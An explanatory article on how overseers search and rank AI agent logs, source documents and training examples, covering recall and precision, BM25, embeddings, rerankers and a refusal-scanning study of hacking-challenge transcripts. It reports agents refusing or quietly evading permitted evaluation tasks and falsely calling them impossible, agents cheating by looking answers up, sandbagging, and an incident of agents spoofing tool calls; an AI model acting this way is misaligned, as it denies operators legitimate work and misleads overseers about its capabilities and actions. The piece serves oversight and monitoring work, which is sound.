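# Finding and ranking AI logs, source documents and training examples for oversight review

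## What does an overseer search for, and how is a search judged?

The operator of a chatbot can store every message between the system and its users. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Its record is longer and includes its instructions, the reasoning it wrote out, every tool call and whatever the tool returned. Developers, outside evaluators, auditors and regulators use these records to learn how a system behaved and why, but nobody will ever read most of them.

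*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example in which an agent attempts 40 hacking challenges ten times each. Each of the 400 runs may last up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes), so the whole test could reach a billion tokens. Oversight therefore depends on search, in which software picks out a small number of records for a person to read. The query is whatever the reviewer gives the software to work from, such as keywords, a question, a written rubric or an example record.

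### Three collections

Logged outputs are the most familiar thing to search. A log is any record that a running AI system leaves, including inputs, outputs, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and metadata such as timestamps. A transcript is the ordered log of one conversation or one agent run. An evaluator might search last month's test runs for those in which the agent looked up the answer online instead of solving the task.

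Source documents are the texts a system drew on while it worked, such as web pages it retrieved or company files it opened. If an assistant tells a customer that refunds are possible for 60 days, an overseer looks for the document that claim came from and checks whether the document supports it.

Training examples are the texts the model learned from. If a model flatters users who hold mistaken beliefs, its developer will want to know which of perhaps millions of examples taught it to do so.

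"Relevant" means something different for logs, source documents and training examples. A log is relevant if it shows the behaviour in question, which a careful reader can usually see in the log itself. To judge a source document, the reader needs to compare it with the output. A training example is relevant if it changed the model, and even careful reading may not establish this, because a text can resemble the output without having affected the model.

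### Why the records exist

Evaluators keep logs to check that a test measured what they intended. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, a model scored unexpectedly low on hacking challenges. Reading a few transcripts showed that it sometimes declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. The low score therefore probably partly measured the model's willingness, which the researchers could not have known from the score alone.

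Security is another reason. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, point out that when a coding agent's session ends, colleagues have no one to question about the change. If a tool or model later turns out to be compromised, the operator has to use its name to find every session that used it, then find the code those sessions produced. Finding the sessions requires a search index. Kainan and Hershman work for JFrog, a software vendor with an interest in the matter, and their paper proposes a system of signed records but does not report one in operation. The need is real, though, since developers and outside investigators had to search logs on a large scale after security incidents in 2026.

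Under the European Union's AI Act, *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, to follow the product after its sale, and to monitor it in use. *Article 26*, paragraph 6 (European Commission's AI Act pages) requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Kainan and Hershman note that Article 19 puts a matching duty on providers.

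As of October 2026, none of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and at 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of Annex I products. It also says the dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

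Neither Article 12 nor Article 26(6) specifies how to search the logs or what share of risky events a search must find. Publications also differ on what the logs should contain. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats Article 12 as a reason to keep experiment records that can be traced back to the training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging the usual technical events (inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors) is not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

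A search can only find logs that were captured and kept. If a problem comes to light in the eighth month and the deployer deleted its logs after the sixth, no query will find them. Nor will a query find a session that the logging software never captured. Kainan and Hershman insist that an operator should not treat missing logs as a pass.

### What the search is for

An overseer may want one good example of something, every case of it, or an estimate of how common it is. People often confuse these aims, but a search that is adequate for one can be useless for another.

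One example is enough to prove that something happens. Dubois and colleagues cite AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. A single transcript containing that path proves the flaw exists. The searcher can therefore look wherever an instance seems likely, and missing nearly all the others does little harm. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking in places such as successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by agents that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones.

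Finding every case is much harder. An operator who must trace all the sessions that used a compromised tool can put up with a good many false alarms, as long as someone has time to read them, but each missed session is a hole in the investigation. Forty finds prove that there are at least forty. They leave open whether there is a forty-first, and the only way to learn about that is to look at what the search left out. For this reason Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to sample and read the records a scanner did *not* flag. (A scanner, in their usage, is any automated check over logs, whether a fixed text pattern or a language model that answers a question about each transcript.)

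Mistakes on individual records matter less when the goal is to estimate how common something is. A researcher who knows how often a scanner misses and how often it raises a false alarm can correct the total without knowing which records it got wrong. How the records were sampled matters more. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental-health crises that make up 5% of conversations. This helps the reader learn about crises, but it makes them a larger share of the sample than of all conversations, so anyone who wants a rate has to correct for the oversampling first.

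In their own refusal study, the researchers first used a scanner that looked for the strings "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" in the agent's messages. It found a few cases, which was enough to confirm that refusals occurred. But it could not count them reliably, because the models refused in varied language and some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. The researchers replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

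### Recall, precision and rarity

Two numbers describe how well a search did. *Recall* is the share of relevant records that the search finds. *Precision* is the share of the records it finds that are relevant. Precision depends more than most people expect on *prevalence*, the share of all records in the collection that are relevant.

A scanner can find most of the relevant logs and rarely flag an irrelevant one, yet still have low precision if relevant logs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million logs are relevant, and a scanner has 90% recall and flags 0.1% of the irrelevant logs. It finds 90 relevant logs but also flags about 10,000 irrelevant ones. Its precision is therefore about 0.9%, meaning that fewer than one in a hundred flagged logs is relevant.

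Nothing is wrong with the scanner. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and prevalence *p*, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), and when *p* is tiny the second term below the line swamps the first. The same scanner on more common behaviours gives quite different results:

| Relevant logs among 10 million | Prevalence | True finds | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
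| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 700,000 | 7% | 630,000 | 9,300 | 98.5% |

The last row is plausible. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face. The review found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. At that rate, nearly every flag from such a scanner would be worth opening.

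So a good test result does not guarantee a usable search. Dubois and colleagues report that their refusal scanner reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998 on a validation set of 400 samples. They also advise that a validation set should cover every category in the rubric, with synthetic cases if real ones are scarce. This is sensible because nobody can measure recall on a behaviour that never appears, but it makes the behaviour far more common in the test than in the collection. On a test set of 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant logs, the scanner from the example would find about 90 of the relevant ones and most likely raise no false alarms, so its precision would look perfect. A hundred irrelevant logs are too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, and that rate determines how well the scanner works on 10 million logs.

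Rarity also makes prevalence hard to estimate. The scanner in the example flags 0.1009% of the logs, about a hundred times the true rate. To correct for this, a researcher can subtract the false-alarm rate from the share flagged, then divide by recall minus the false-alarm rate. With exact inputs, this gives the true figure of 100 logs. But if the researcher believes the false-alarm rate is 0.10% when it is really 0.11%, the corrected estimate is about 1,200. Reading a plain random sample avoids this problem, but 1,000 logs drawn at random have only about a 1% chance of including even one of the 100.

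All of these numbers also depend on what counts as relevant, which can change during the work. When Dubois and colleagues reviewed their scanner's results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include these cases. Recall measured before and after that change refers to different sets of records. The unit of counting also affects how rare refusals appear, because a transcript of two hundred messages counts as containing a refusal even if only one message refuses.

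### Ranking, and searching in stages

Reading all 10,090 flagged logs in the example would take one person about 336 hours at two minutes a log. If the reviewer has time for only 200, the flag is not much help, because 200 flagged logs picked at random would contain, on average, fewer than two relevant ones. The order in which the logs appear then determines which ones the reviewer sees.

A *top-k ranking* supplies that order. The software scores every record, sorts by score and shows the first *k*, where *k* is usually the number that someone has time to read. Suppose a ranking puts 60 of the 90 true finds among the first 200. Precision at 200 is then 30%, and recall at 200 is 60%, because the collection contains 100 relevant logs and 60 of them are in the first 200. The scanner still flags the same 10,090 logs, but the reviewer now finds 60 useful ones instead of two.

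Flagging records amounts to ranking them and choosing a cutoff, which Dubois and colleagues advise setting by how much one can tolerate each kind of error. Ranking also requires scores that distinguish between the records near the top, but Dubois and colleagues warn that language models sometimes cluster their scores at particular values, such as the ends of the scale. If 3,000 logs share the highest score and a person reads 200 of them, which 200 is a matter of chance. Training examples often have no natural cutoff, because a great many may each have shifted the model slightly. The useful question is which ones shifted it most.

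Having a capable language model read 10 million transcripts may cost too much, while searching them all for a text pattern is cheap. The usual solution is a *cascade*, a staged search in which a cheap filter passes a small share of the records to a slower, more careful check, which may pass a smaller share still to a person. Dubois and colleagues give a simple example. To find agents that cheated by searching the web, an overseer first flags every run that used the internet, then reviews those runs by hand. The filter will flag many runs in which the agent didn't cheat, but the review sorts them out. If the filter misses a run in which the agent did cheat, no later stage can catch it, so the first filter has to be the stage that misses the fewest relevant records.

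## How do text indexes and ranking methods work?

The first stage of a cascade has to cover every record in the collection, so it must use almost no computation per record. Search software therefore does most of the work in advance, reading the collection once to build an index. It then answers each query from the index without opening most of the records.

### Searching by words

Almost every search system uses an *inverted index*, which the textbook chapter *Basic Techniques* defines as a mapping from terms to the places where they occur in a collection. It resembles the index at the back of a book. Suppose an operator wants to search 1,000,000 logs for those in which an agent used "curl" to reach "pypi". Curl is a command that fetches data from a web address, and PyPI is the Python Package Index, from which programmers download software packages. The index holds one list of the 50,000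 logs that contain "curl" and another of the 200 that contain "pypi", along with the number of times the word occurs in each log. To answer the query, the software merges the two lists without reading the roughly 950,000 logs that contain neither word.

How the software splits text into words matters more for logs than for ordinary prose. A search for "pypi" will find a log containing "pypi.org" if the software splits at punctuation, but will miss it without any warning if the software splits only at spaces. Other structures, such as suffix arrays, are better for finding a long passage word for word.

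The merged list may still hold tens of thousands of logs, so the software needs to rank them. The standard formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive from the aim of ordering documents by how likely they are to be relevant. The search library Lucene uses a version that *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020) sets out in full. The score of a log *D* for a query *Q* is

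score(*D*, *Q*) = Σ IDF(*q*) × *f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *b* · |*D*| / avgdl))

where

IDF(*q*) = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5)).

The sum runs over the words *q* in the query. *N* is the number of logs in the collection, and *n* is the number that contain *q*. *f* is the number of times *q* occurs in *D*. |*D*| is the length of *D* in words, and avgdl is the average length of the logs. The operator chooses *k*₁, commonly 1.2, and *b*, commonly 0.75.

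Inverse document frequency (IDF) measures how rare a word is. For "curl" it is ln(1 + 950,000.5 / 50,000.5), or about 3.0, and for "pypi" it is about 8.5. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the weight from going negative. The textbook page *Okapi BM25* notes that an older version of the formula gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half the documents.

The rest of the formula counts occurrences, with diminishing returns. In a log of average length, the bracket after *k*₁ equals 1, so the factor is 2.2*f* / (*f* + 1.2). This factor is 1 for one occurrence and 1.96 for ten, and it never reaches 2.2. A log that mentions "pypi" once therefore scores 8.5, while a log that mentions "curl" ten times scores 5.9. Even a thousand mentions of "curl" would score below 6.6. Robertson and Zaragoza call this *saturation*. They reason that repetition can at most establish that a document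 is about the word, and after that another mention adds nothing. This suits agent logs well, since an agent that keeps retrying a failed command will print the same word hundreds of times.

The length setting *b* suits agent logs less well. Robertson and Zaragoza give two reasons why a document might be long: its author uses more words to say the same thing, or the document covers more ground. Only the first is a reason to discount word counts in long documents. At *b* = 0.75 the discount is so heavy that one "pypi" in a log ten times the average length scores only 1.8, less than one "curl" in a log of average length. But a long agent run usually covers more steps, and the step that matters may occur only once. A reviewer looking for single events should lower *b* or cut the transcripts into pieces first. Robertson and Zaragoza concede that their model gives no guidance on how to set *b*.

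Different programs also produce different scores from the same logs. *BM25S* (2024), which describes a fast implementation, warns that the many variants of the formula can cause confusion. Some leave out the factor (*k*₁ + 1), which *Integrating the Probabilistic Models BM25/BM25F into Lucene* (2009) explains as making a single occurrence in an average document count as 1. Leaving it out shrinks every score by the same factor, so the order stays the same. More importantly, a BM25 score is not a probability, because the derivation drops several quantities that do not affect the order. A cutoff of "8 or more" therefore means something different for each query.

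Before running a search, a reviewer can use the index to see how many documents contain a word and so how much weight the word will carry, as *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) points out. If "pypi" had a count of zero, the reviewer might suspect that the software had split the text incorrectly. A word in 600,000 of the million logs would have a weight of about 0.5 and would hardly change the order of the results.

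Once the reviewer has found some relevant logs, they can improve the query. If *R* logs are known to be relevant and *r* of them contain a certain word, Robertson and Zaragoza give that word the weight

ln [ (*r* + 0.5)(*N* − *R* − *n* + *r* + 0.5) / ((*n* − *r* + 0.5)(*R* − *r* + 0.5)) ].

To choose new words for the query, they multiply this weight by *r*. Suppose that "wheel", a format for Python packages, occurs in 8 of 10 relevant logs and in 5,000 logs overall. Its weight is 6.5, so its product is 8 × 6.5 = 52. An odd file name that occurs in one of the ten logs and in one other has a higher weight, 11.6, but its product is only 1 × 11.6 = 11.6, and adding it would find at most one new log. "Wheel" therefore goes into the query first. This method is good at finding more cases like the ones already found, but it can draw the search away from cases of a different kind.

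These methods depend on the query and the document sharing words. The Python Package Index serves its files from pythonhosted.org, so a download log may not contain "pypi", and searching for that word would then add nothing to the log's score. The keyword scanner for refusals in the hacking study failed for the same reason.

### Searching by meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Developers train the network on pairs of queries and matching texts, adjusting it until matching pairs point in similar directions and mismatched pairs do not. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*:

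cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions affect the result. For example, with two numbers per text, a query at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 to a log at (0.8, 0.6) and 0 to one at (0.8, −0.6). Real embeddings are much longer. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, tested a small model that produces 768 numbers per text and a larger one that produces 2,560.

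The network embeds the records once, in advance, and the software stores the results. When a query arrives, the network embeds only the query, which keeps the amount of computation practical. However, the network has to summarise each log before the query is available.

A log containing "fetched the package from the mirror" can now match a query about software downloads even if they share no words. But similarity depends on the training pairs, so two logs about installing packages may lie close together even if only one of the agents followed its instructions.

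### Cutting transcripts into chunks

Embedding models accept only a limited amount of text, so the software cuts long transcripts into *chunks* and embeds each one separately. With chunks of 500 tokens, the 400 hacking runs would produce up to two million vectors. Each vector contains 2,560 numbers of four bytes each, so two million would take up about 20 gigabytes.

Chunking would be useful even if models accepted text of any length. *SkillRep* (2026) studied search over documents that describe skills for AI agents. The researchers padded the relevant documents with sections that the requests did not need and left the requests unchanged. Search with one vector per document got worse, while search over separate sections did not. They attribute this to dilution, because a vector for the whole document has to represent the irrelevant parts too. They did not test transcripts, but a long agent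 run in which one step matters also consists mostly of irrelevant text.

Chunking separates evidence that lies far apart in a transcript. If the user forbids changes to a database at step 3 and the agent deletes a table at step 180, neither chunk shows a violation on its own. Letting neighbouring chunks overlap helps only with evidence that straddles a cut. Some operators attach the user's instructions to every chunk, which would help here but uses up space and makes all the chunks of a run more alike. Ranking whole transcripts by their highest-scoring chunk also favours long transcripts, because one with 5,000 chunks has far more chances of a high score by accident than one with five.

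### Finding close vectors quickly

Comparing a query with two million vectors of 2,560 numbers each takes about five billion multiplications. That is manageable for a single reviewer, but not for a service with billions of chunks or thousands of queries an hour. Such services use *approximate nearest-neighbour search*, which compares the query with only a small share of the vectors and so will miss some of the closest ones.

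Some methods build a graph. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links every vector to a few dozen near neighbours. It also places a random fraction of the vectors on a second layer, a fraction of those on a third, and so on, so links on the upper layers span longer distances. A search starts at the top layer and moves from each vector to whichever neighbour is closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, the search drops down a layer. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates and explores their neighbours until the list stops improving. The search will miss a relevant vector if its path never passes near that vector. A longer candidate list makes misses less likely but slows the search.

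Another approach sorts the vectors into clusters. With 1,000 clusters of about 2,000 vectors each, the software compares the query with the 1,000 cluster centres and then searches only the nearest ten clusters. This takes about 21,000 comparisons instead of two million. The close matches it misses tend to lie just inside the border of a cluster it did not search.

Indexes often combine clustering with compression. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) mentions one compression method, *product quantisation*, as a way to save space. The software splits each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the ID of the closest entry in a small codebook. With 320 pieces of eight numbers and one byte per piece, a vector shrinks from 10,240 bytes to 320. Similarities calculated from the compressed vectors are approximate, so the software often recalculates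 them for the best candidates with the full vectors. The loss of recall from clustering and compression depends on the settings and the collection, so operators have to measure it on their own data.

Some records may never rank first, even in an exact search. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes documents that cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query. This can happen when vectors differ in length and the software ranks by the product *q* · *d*, because if a vector is surrounded by others, at least one of them will score higher for any query. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes this, since each vector then scores highest for a query that points in the same direction.

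### Comparing word by word, and reading the pair

*Late interaction* keeps more detail by storing one vector for every token. ColBERT, which introduced the method in 2020, scores a record by taking each query token, finding the most similar token in the record, and adding up these best matches:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

Here *i* runs over the tokens of the query and *j* over those of the record. A rare name in the query can match its exact counterpart even in a long chunk, and "hid" can still match "concealed". The main drawback is storage. With 128 numbers per token, a chunk of 500 tokens takes 64,000 numbers, 25 times as many as a single vector of 2,560.

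A *reranker* processes the query and the record together. The classic form is a *cross-encoder*, a network that takes both texts as one input and returns a score. A general language model can also rerank if the reviewer gives it the query and a list of candidates. Because a reranker has the query while it processes the record, it can check conditions such as "the agent deleted the table after the user had forbidden it", provided both events are in the text it receives. *ReasonRank* (2025) and *QReason* (2026) describe rerankers that reason about a passage before ranking it.

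A reranker can't do its work in advance because it must process each record again for every query. Reranking 100 chunks of 500 tokens means processing 50,000 tokens, and reranking all two million chunks would mean processing a billion. A reranker therefore works on a short list from a search that uses less compute, and it cannot recover anything that search left out. Text that someone wrote in a log to mislead the reranker can also affect its ranking.

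### Combining word and embedding results

Since BM25 and embeddings miss different records, many systems run both. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them makes little sense. *Reciprocal rank fusion* instead combines the two lists using only each record's rank. Each record receives 1 / (60 + rank) for each list it appears in, and the software sorts by the total. The 60 is a conventional setting that limits how much the top positions count.

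A log in 20th place on both lists receives 2/80, or 0.025. A log in first place on one list and missing from the other receives 1/61, or about 0.016. Any log ranked 61st or better on both lists scores higher than a log that is first on one and missing from the other. That is reasonable for web search, where agreement between methods is a good sign. But if an overseer runs two methods because each finds logs the other misses, combining the scores pushes those logs down. For finding every case, it is safer to read the top of each list separately.

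### Can one vector represent every answer?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, argue that vectors of a fixed length cannot return every set of records that someone might ask for. They consider *n* records with vectors of *d* numbers, all scaled to length 1. For every possible set of *k* records, they require a query vector that scores each record in the set at least 2γ higher than any record outside it. They prove that this is possible only if

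*d* ≥ ln C(*n*, *k*) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* records from *n*.

The proof uses a packing argument. Any two different sets of the same size each contain a record that the other lacks, so their query vectors must rank those two records in opposite orders, by a margin. This forces the query vectors at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. These balls must all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, which in *d* dimensions has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^*d* of them. With γ = 0.1 and a million records, sets of two need at least 12 dimensions, sets of 100 need at least 425, and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

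Weller and colleagues tested how close one can get to the bound by dropping text and letting an optimiser place the vectors freely. They added records until the optimiser could no longer make every pair retrievable, which happened at 47 records with 12 dimensions and at 626 with 45. Extending the curve gave 4 million records for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096, but both estimates are far beyond the 45 dimensions where the curve stops.

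They then built a test called LIMIT to try the idea on real models. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things that a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Every query has exactly two right answers. All the answers come from a pool of 46 people, whom the researchers chose because 46 people form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give every query a different pair. Any person reading the documents would find the task trivial. The models did badly:

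| System on LIMIT | Recall in the top 2 | Recall in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 23.1% | 54.8% |
| Promptriever (one vector) | 3.0% | 18.9% |
| GritLM (one vector) | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| Gemini Embeddings (one vector) | 1.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (one vector) | 0.8% | 4.8% |

Training an embedding model on similar examples with other attributes hardly helped, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter was not the cause. In a smaller version that contained only the 46 people, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro read all the documents and queries at once and answered every query correctly, while the best embedding model's recall in the top two results stayed below 60%.

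BM25 did well because the query and document used the same term for each item. When the researchers replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms ("spectacles" for "glasses"), BM25's recall fell by more than 89%, to below that of most embedding models, while Qwen3's fell by 38.9%.

Weller and colleagues' own experiment casts doubt on whether the number of dimensions explains these failures, since the optimiser fitted all pairs of 46 records into 12 dimensions and models with 4,096 still failed on the small version. In *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) show that if relevant records only have to score higher than the others, by any amount, the number of dimensions needed depends on the size of the answer set and not on the size of the collection. Rounding would erase very small differences in score, so in practice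 some gap is necessary. But Wang and colleagues also show that the largest possible gap for a set of *k* records is about 1/√*k*, however many dimensions there are. For sets of 100 this is 0.1, half of what Weller and colleagues assumed when they calculated the figure of 425. No embedding of any size could therefore meet the requirement behind their figures for sets of 100 and 1,000. With the largest possible gap, the bound for sets of 1,000 drops from 3,296 to about 1,900, and existing models have more dimensions than that.

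In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) prove that a dimension of the order of *k* log(*n*/*k*) is necessary and sufficient for gaps of the largest possible order. This result is more encouraging because, with the logarithm, a collection can grow a thousandfold and need only modestly longer vectors. They also repeated the experiment with freely placed vectors and found that another training objective succeeded in much smaller dimensions, so the 2025 curve partly reflects the choice of objective.

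Wikum and colleagues tested 20 real datasets. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate the best vector for each query. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal query vectors found more than 95% of the relevant documents. The models' own query vectors rarely found more than half, and often found less than a quarter. On LIMIT, a Qwen3 model learned its training queries perfectly but found 6.8% of the answers to new queries about the same 46 people. A late-interaction model with the same training found 99.8%, perhaps because it can match words in the query directly to words in the document.

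This shows that good query vectors exist, but it doesn't show that a model could find them from a query's text. Wikum and colleagues also construct an artificial task in which a broad class of training methods would need exponentially many steps to learn good query vectors. They acknowledge that the task is contrived and that part of the gap on real data may come from their training set-up.

Theory also supports late interaction. *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that earlier work had left open whether a single vector as long as all the token vectors combined could do equally well. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between single-vector and multi-vector methods in ranking documents is exponential. On ANDOR, a test they built from their proof, single-vector models did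 poorly and barely improved with training, while late-interaction models improved substantially.

The replies make it unlikely that vector length is currently the main obstacle, but the practical result for a reviewer is much the same. An embedding search for a specific attribute can miss relevant logs even when the attribute appears in plain words in every one. A word search would find those logs, but it would miss logs worded differently from the query.

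### Queries that require reasoning

Many oversight questions have no words or obvious topic in common with the relevant logs. For example, if a reviewer asks for runs in which an agent tried to look less capable than it was, the relevant logs may contain only wrong answers to easy questions.

*BRIGHT* (2024), the standard test of this kind of search, has 1,384 queries in 12 tasks. In one task, the query is a programming problem and the relevant records are other problems solved with the same technique. Other queries are questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes how annotators followed the links in good answers to these questions to find the pages the answers relied on. They then searched for pages on the same topic that did not help answer the question and added them as decoys, so a method that matches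 topics will retrieve the decoys too.

When BRIGHT appeared, the best system scored 24.3 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 100 that covers the first ten results and gives more credit for relevant ones near the top. Adding a language model's written reasoning to the query raised scores, but the best stayed below 30. Researchers have since built retrieval models specifically for such queries, including ReasonIR, RaDeR and Diver (*Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, 2026), so the 2024 scores don't show how well current systems perform.

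Embedding models without that special training still do poorly. In October 2026 Wikum and colleagues trained two of them on part of BRIGHT's queries. On those queries the models found 95.7% and 98.2% of the relevant documents, but on new queries in the same categories they found only 14.8% and 24.5%. These are recall figures and cannot be compared with the nDCG scores. An overseer who tunes an embedding model on past incidents risks a similar failure on new ones, and testing the model on the past incidents would not reveal it.

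A language model can also rewrite the query before the search. In *TongSearch-QR* (2025), the model reasons about what a relevant document would contain, and BM25 then searches with the result. For logs, a model might turn "the agent hid a mistake" into concrete traces such as a deleted error file or an edited test. This keeps computation per record low because the model reasons only once per query. How well the search works depends on whether the model guesses the right traces.

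Newer benchmarks extend the approach. BRIGHT-PRO, from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, builds on the Stack Exchange questions because they come closest to reasoning in ordinary language. R2MED, described in *ReasonRank*, has 876 medical queries, including some for clinical evidence or similar cases. Neither benchmark covers transcripts of AI systems, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well a search for subtle misbehaviour would work.

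The table compares the methods, using the example sizes above (chunks of 500 tokens and vectors of 2,560 numbers).

| Method | What it matches | Cost per record | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on an inverted index | Shared words, above all rare ones | A few index entries; no work at query time for records without the query's words | The same event in other words |
| One embedding per chunk | Overall meaning | One model reading in advance, about 10 kilobytes of storage, one vector comparison per query | A single detail or name; evidence spread over several chunks |
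| Approximate nearest-neighbour search | The same as embeddings | Far fewer comparisons: about 1% of the vectors in the clustering example | Close vectors off the search path or in unopened clusters |
| Late interaction | Each query token with its closest token in the record | One model reading in advance, about 25 times the storage of a single embedding | Links that only reasoning would reveal |
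| Cross-encoder or language-model reranker | The whole query with the whole record | One model reading for every query | Anything the earlier search left out |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | Records that rank well on several lists | Almost nothing beyond the searches it combines | Records that only one method found |

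## How do reviewers and monitors search logged outputs?

Every index and ranking method needs a query, but reviewers often start without one. They may know only that a test score looks wrong. Dubois and colleagues set out seven steps for getting from a suspicion like this to a result others can check: define the purpose, organise the logs in a database, read some of them, narrow the question, build a scanner, validate it, and use the results. They illustrate the steps with their study of refusals in hacking challenges.

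### The refusal example, step by step

For quality control, the researchers wanted to know whether anything had invalidated the agents' scores on challenges from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. They needed to know how the challenges were set up as well as what was in the transcripts. For instance, the agents could submit as many flags as they liked, and nobody had told them explicitly that this was an evaluation.

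The researchers then gathered the logs, removed empty and incomplete runs, and put the remaining fields into a standard form. This gave them a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models on 15 challenges. Removing incomplete runs is common, but it can affect what a search finds. If a provider blocks a model halfway through a task and the software marks the run as incomplete, a search for refusals won't find that run.

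In the third step, they read some low-scoring runs, noticed the refusals and used the keyword scanner to search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The scanner fell short partly because models of different generations word their refusals differently. A longer keyword list would have caught only wordings someone had already seen, and would have missed agents that avoided the task by drifting into another activity without saying so.

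This narrowed the researchers' question for the fourth step from whether they could trust the evaluation to whether refusals were causing the failures. They also wrote down what would count as evidence, including open refusals and evasion.

For the fifth step, they wrote a prompt that asked a language model to put each transcript into one of four categories:

- *No refusal*: the agent makes an honest attempt.
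- *Partial refusal*: the agent refuses at some point but still makes meaningful progress.
- *Indirect refusal*: the agent avoids the task without openly refusing.
- *Critical refusal*: the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The scanner's developers had the model read each transcript in full because an agent may refuse at first and comply later, and only a full reading can distinguish a partial refusal from a critical one. They had considered splitting the transcripts or letting the model stop at the first refusal, either of which would have saved a lot of computation. They tested the scanner on ten transcripts, then on ten more. In these trials it sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading it, so they clarified the task in its prompt.

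The sixth step was to compare the scanner with human labels. One researcher did the labelling, on the grounds that refusal is fairly objective. Dubois and colleagues say that qualities such as harmfulness or tone need several raters because people often disagree about them. The scanner chose the correct category out of four for 99.0% of the 400 validation samples.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. Dubois and colleagues name GPT-5 as the scanner model but credit the score to Sonnet 4, and they advise validating the whole set-up again whenever the model changes. They also used the validation results to widen the definition of indirect refusal, then compared the scanner with the validation set again. A scanner corrected on one set of examples will tend to do better on those examples than on new ones, so measuring how much the change helped would require newly labelled examples.

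The last step is to use the results. The researchers counted refusals for each model, and they suggest rerunning the refused tasks or testing whether refusal predicts failure. They acknowledge how much of their advice rests on informal experience. They also leave questions unanswered, including how large a validation set should be, how much a scanner's answers vary between two runs on the same log, and how quickly its reliability falls as transcripts get longer.

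### What evaluators have found this way

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where many of these researchers work, has also looked for refusals on a larger scale. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 runs in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 private hacking challenges. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Several agents gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages stated in some form that the task was impossible with the information provided. AISI had instructed the models to call a tool on every turn, but two agents did so less than half the time.

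As in the Cybench study, the pass rates probably understate what some of the models could do, but it is unclear by how much. An agent might have failed the tasks it refused anyway, especially if they were mainly the hardest ones. To find out, an evaluator would have to get the agent to attempt those tasks and score it again.

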